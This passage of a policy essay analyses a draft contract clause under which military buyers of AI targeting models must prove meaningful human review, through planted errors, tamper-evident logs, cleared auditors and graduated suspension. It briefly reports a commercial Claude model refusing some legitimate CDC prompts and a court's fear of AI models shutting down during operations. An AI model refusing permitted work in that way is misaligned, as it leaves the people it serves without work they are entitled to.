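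The result takes time to become reliable. If an officer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, his true rate could be from about 70% to 97%. If he catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%. With two planted errors per shift, one officer would need 50 shifts to see 100 of them, but a team of eight would see that many in seven. Under the volume limit of 32 decisions each, the eight officers could still review 30 real proposals each, for a total of 240, the number in the invented case.

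Planted errors in a live queue are dangerous unless the software blocks any action on them. An officer might also dismiss a real warning sign as another test. The customer could avoid both problems by testing officers only in training, but officers who know they are being tested pay more attention, so the measured rate of catching errors would be too high.

A customer could cheat by planting absurd mistakes, such as a school bus labelled as a tank, or by warning the officers. The auditor should therefore choose the planted cases, base them on mistakes the system has really made, and keep the list secret from the unit. A second team should recheck a sample of refusals to find officers who score well by refusing almost everything.

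Militaries already test the models used in this process. According to the California court, the Pentagon gives each new Claude model prompts that imitate real applications and compares its answers with those of earlier models and of people. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a SIPRI study, reports that Britain launched a pilot in November 2025, the AI Model Arena, which evaluates models against the defence ministry's benchmarks. The study cautions that tests give only a partial picture of how machine-learning systems fail. Neither description mentions a test of whether the officer who reviews the model's answers would catch a wrong one. A planted error tests the officer and the model together, which matters because a wrong strike requires both to fail.

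### Who can inspect the records?

An auditor with a security clearance could open a random sample of files and judge the sources and written reasons, which an automatic count can't do. The auditor could tell the AI company only whether the customer had passed, without describing any target.

Auditors can get security clearances, but it takes a long time. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects. The customer's government grants the clearance and can withdraw it, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose access. OpenAI relies on its own cleared engineers and researchers, who understand the model well but work for a company that wants to keep the contract. An inspector from another part of government, such as an inspector general, would have less to gain from either side but would probably need technical help.

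A customer can also manipulate an audit by choosing which files the auditor reviews. To prevent this, the auditor should draw the sample from the log after receiving that day's hash, because nobody can then remove an entry undetected.

Contract duties known as flow-down terms would require each contractor to accept the clause, pass it on to its own subcontractors and sell the product only to armies that accept it too. The signed contracts would identify who is bound but wouldn't prove compliance. A subcontractor might leave the clause out, or a contractor might refuse an inspection by calling its software a trade secret. The AI company could require each contractor to name every product that contains its model and let the auditor trace a sample of proposals from the model to the strike.

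### What happens after a breach?

Termination, the remedy OpenAI names, is so severe that a company may never use it over a few careless approvals. Smaller steps are more credible. An officer who misses too many planted errors would stop approving targets until he retrained and passed the test. If a whole unit failed, its volume limit would fall. If it kept failing, the customer would have to stop using the model for targeting but could still use it for other work. These steps can follow automatically from the test results, and none requires the army to call the supplier during a battle.

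Suspension by the supplier is harder. A supplier without a kill switch could still refuse to deliver the next version, which would hurt the customer over time. In its September ruling, quoted in Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". But the court treated this dependence on new versions as part of the danger Anthropic posed, so a supplier that used it as leverage would confirm the government's fear.

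A company could also sue, but a court may not want to interfere in a war. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause Anthropic's exclusion and said it would not lightly override the department's judgment during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. That case concerned procurement, and a judge asked to stop a targeting system would probably be at least as reluctant.

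According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. A fair suspension clause would therefore require notice, forbid cut-offs during an operation and allow time for retraining. The auditor, not the supplier, should decide whether the customer has failed a test, because a supplier that dislikes a war could misuse even a mild suspension power.

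### Should a supplier have this power at all?

The D.C. Circuit's majority took the military risk seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In a milder civilian case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Internet Governance Project explains that Anthropic had restricted work on pathogens, which is part of the agency's job. Anthropic fixed the problem with its partners, but a commander in combat could not wait for a fix.

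The draft clause avoids this risk because it does not make the model refuse anything. The army's own officers make every decision, under limits that both sides agreed in advance. A commander who breaks the clause in an emergency will still have a working system, and will have to explain the breach afterwards.

The majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk even with "noble intentions", because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson replied that Congress had not meant the law to reach "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", and warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between agreeing and being designated a supply-chain risk. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes the result, no company can safely insist on this clause against the Pentagon's wishes.

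The objection also has some force against the draft itself. A ban on fully autonomous weapons restricts what an army may build, but the draft regulates staffing and command by specifying how many officers must be on a shift and what they must look at. A government could reasonably accept such rules from its own parliament or defence ministry and still resent them from a software company.

### Won't customers go elsewhere?

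In September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Replacements were available. Less than two weeks earlier, the department had added two more companies' models to its AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

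The Pentagon also wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that a news site obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The phrase refers to the model's refusals, not those of human approvers. A model that rarely refuses may be useful to an army, but it leaves the decision to refuse almost entirely to the officer.

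Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the clause even easier to avoid. Their licences can contain the same clause, but the developer cannot monitor use or suspend access. An army that runs such a model on its own computers is bound in practice only by law and its own orders.

One company's usage policy can keep its own model out of a bad system, which may matter to the company, but it can't stop the customer from building the system with another model. As the Internet Governance Project notes, a competitor willing to accommodate the customer can immediately undercut a company that refuses.

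The objection is much weaker if the customer writes the clause. Goussac and Boulanin argue that armies should turn their commitments on responsible AI into "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before they invite bids. The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. A SIPRI event notice on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, likewise describes procurement as the phase when armies specify how people and machines will interact. If an army's invitation to bid requires independent evidence on the approver's screen, a tamper-evident log and support for planted errors, every bidder must provide them, including one offering an open-weight model, so no supplier gains by being less strict.

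Goussac and Boulanin also recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and testing protocols. Their recommendations mostly concern what suppliers must prove to armies, but under the draft clause the army would also have to prove to the supplier how its officers use the product. Governments could publish both sets of requirements together. This would also help inexperienced buyers, because a SIPRI commentary warns that when individual units buy AI for themselves, the purchase may go ahead without review by anyone who understands the technology.

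Armies may not want such requirements. Goussac and Boulanin find that many are under pressure to buy AI faster, and that some may knowingly accept weaker governance under acute threats. Companies told the British parliament that AI products now develop in weeks or months. Each substantial update would require new tests of the officers, but a team of eight that can see 100 planted errors in seven shifts could keep up with a monthly release. The Pentagon is unlikely to be the first customer because it demands "any lawful use". Britain is a better candidate because its defence ministry already requires responsible practices in all its AI projects and has appointed a senior officer in each command to apply them. But its new procurement model does not explain how those practices fit into a purchase.

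### Does secrecy make all this pointless?

Because of secrecy, the public and often the supplier cannot check whether the clause is being followed. Outsiders learn little even about the contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records of four companies' military work that Biddle's publication had to sue to obtain.

Governments routinely inspect secret programmes through people with clearances. The checks in the draft need only three items to leave the classified network: a daily hash, the number of planted errors and the share that officers caught. An army may consider even the catch rate sensitive, because an enemy could learn from it how easily decoys would fool the officers. In that case, the auditor could report only whether the rate met the agreed minimum.

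These arrangements work only while the customer cooperates. If a government refuses to admit an auditor or classifies the auditor's findings, the supplier's only remaining option is to stop selling. The clause can treat a missing audit as a failed one, so the customer at least gains nothing by stalling.

### A precise rule or a broad standard?

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what people must do ("no more than 32 decisions per officer per shift"), from standards, which state an aim and leave its application to later judgment ("approval must be meaningful").

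A rule is easy to apply because an auditor can check it by counting. But a customer that knows exactly what the auditor will check can satisfy those requirements on paper and do nothing more. A standard covers workarounds that the drafters didn't foresee, but someone has to interpret it, usually after the strike. If the customer is an army, the army itself will probably interpret it. Anthropic complained of a related weakness in the Pentagon negotiations, saying that compromise wording came with legalese that would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will".

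One officer reviews 32 proposals in a shift, spending 15 minutes on each. This officer opens every source and writes a reason for every decision, but catches only two of 20 planted errors. Another officer reviews proposed strikes on tanks in an empty desert. She spends six minutes on each, gets through 80 in a shift and catches 19 of 20 planted errors.

A precise rule gives the wrong result for both officers, accepting the first, who hardly notices mistakes, and rejecting the second, who finds nearly all of them. A broad standard could give the right result for both if an impartial judge applied it using the test results. Without those results, the army would say that both officers had exercised judgment, and nobody could disprove it.

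The draft sets minimum rules and adds a standard in its last sentence. A customer that misses a minimum has broken the clause, even if it argues that it used good judgment. Meeting every minimum is not enough if the customer fails the standard. The first officer's approvals fail the standard because a catch rate of 10% is strong evidence that his review rarely changes anything. The annex could set the lowest acceptable catch rate so that the standard does not become a matter of opinion.

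The second officer also breaks the clause at first, because she exceeds the volume limit. Holding her to the limit is a drawback, since her judgment is good and some of the tanks may escape. But the annex sets checking times by type of target, so the army can test its officers on tanks in open desert, show that six minutes are enough and raise her limit to 80. The army then has to produce the evidence before it speeds up, whereas under a flexible standard alone it could speed up first and defend the decision later.
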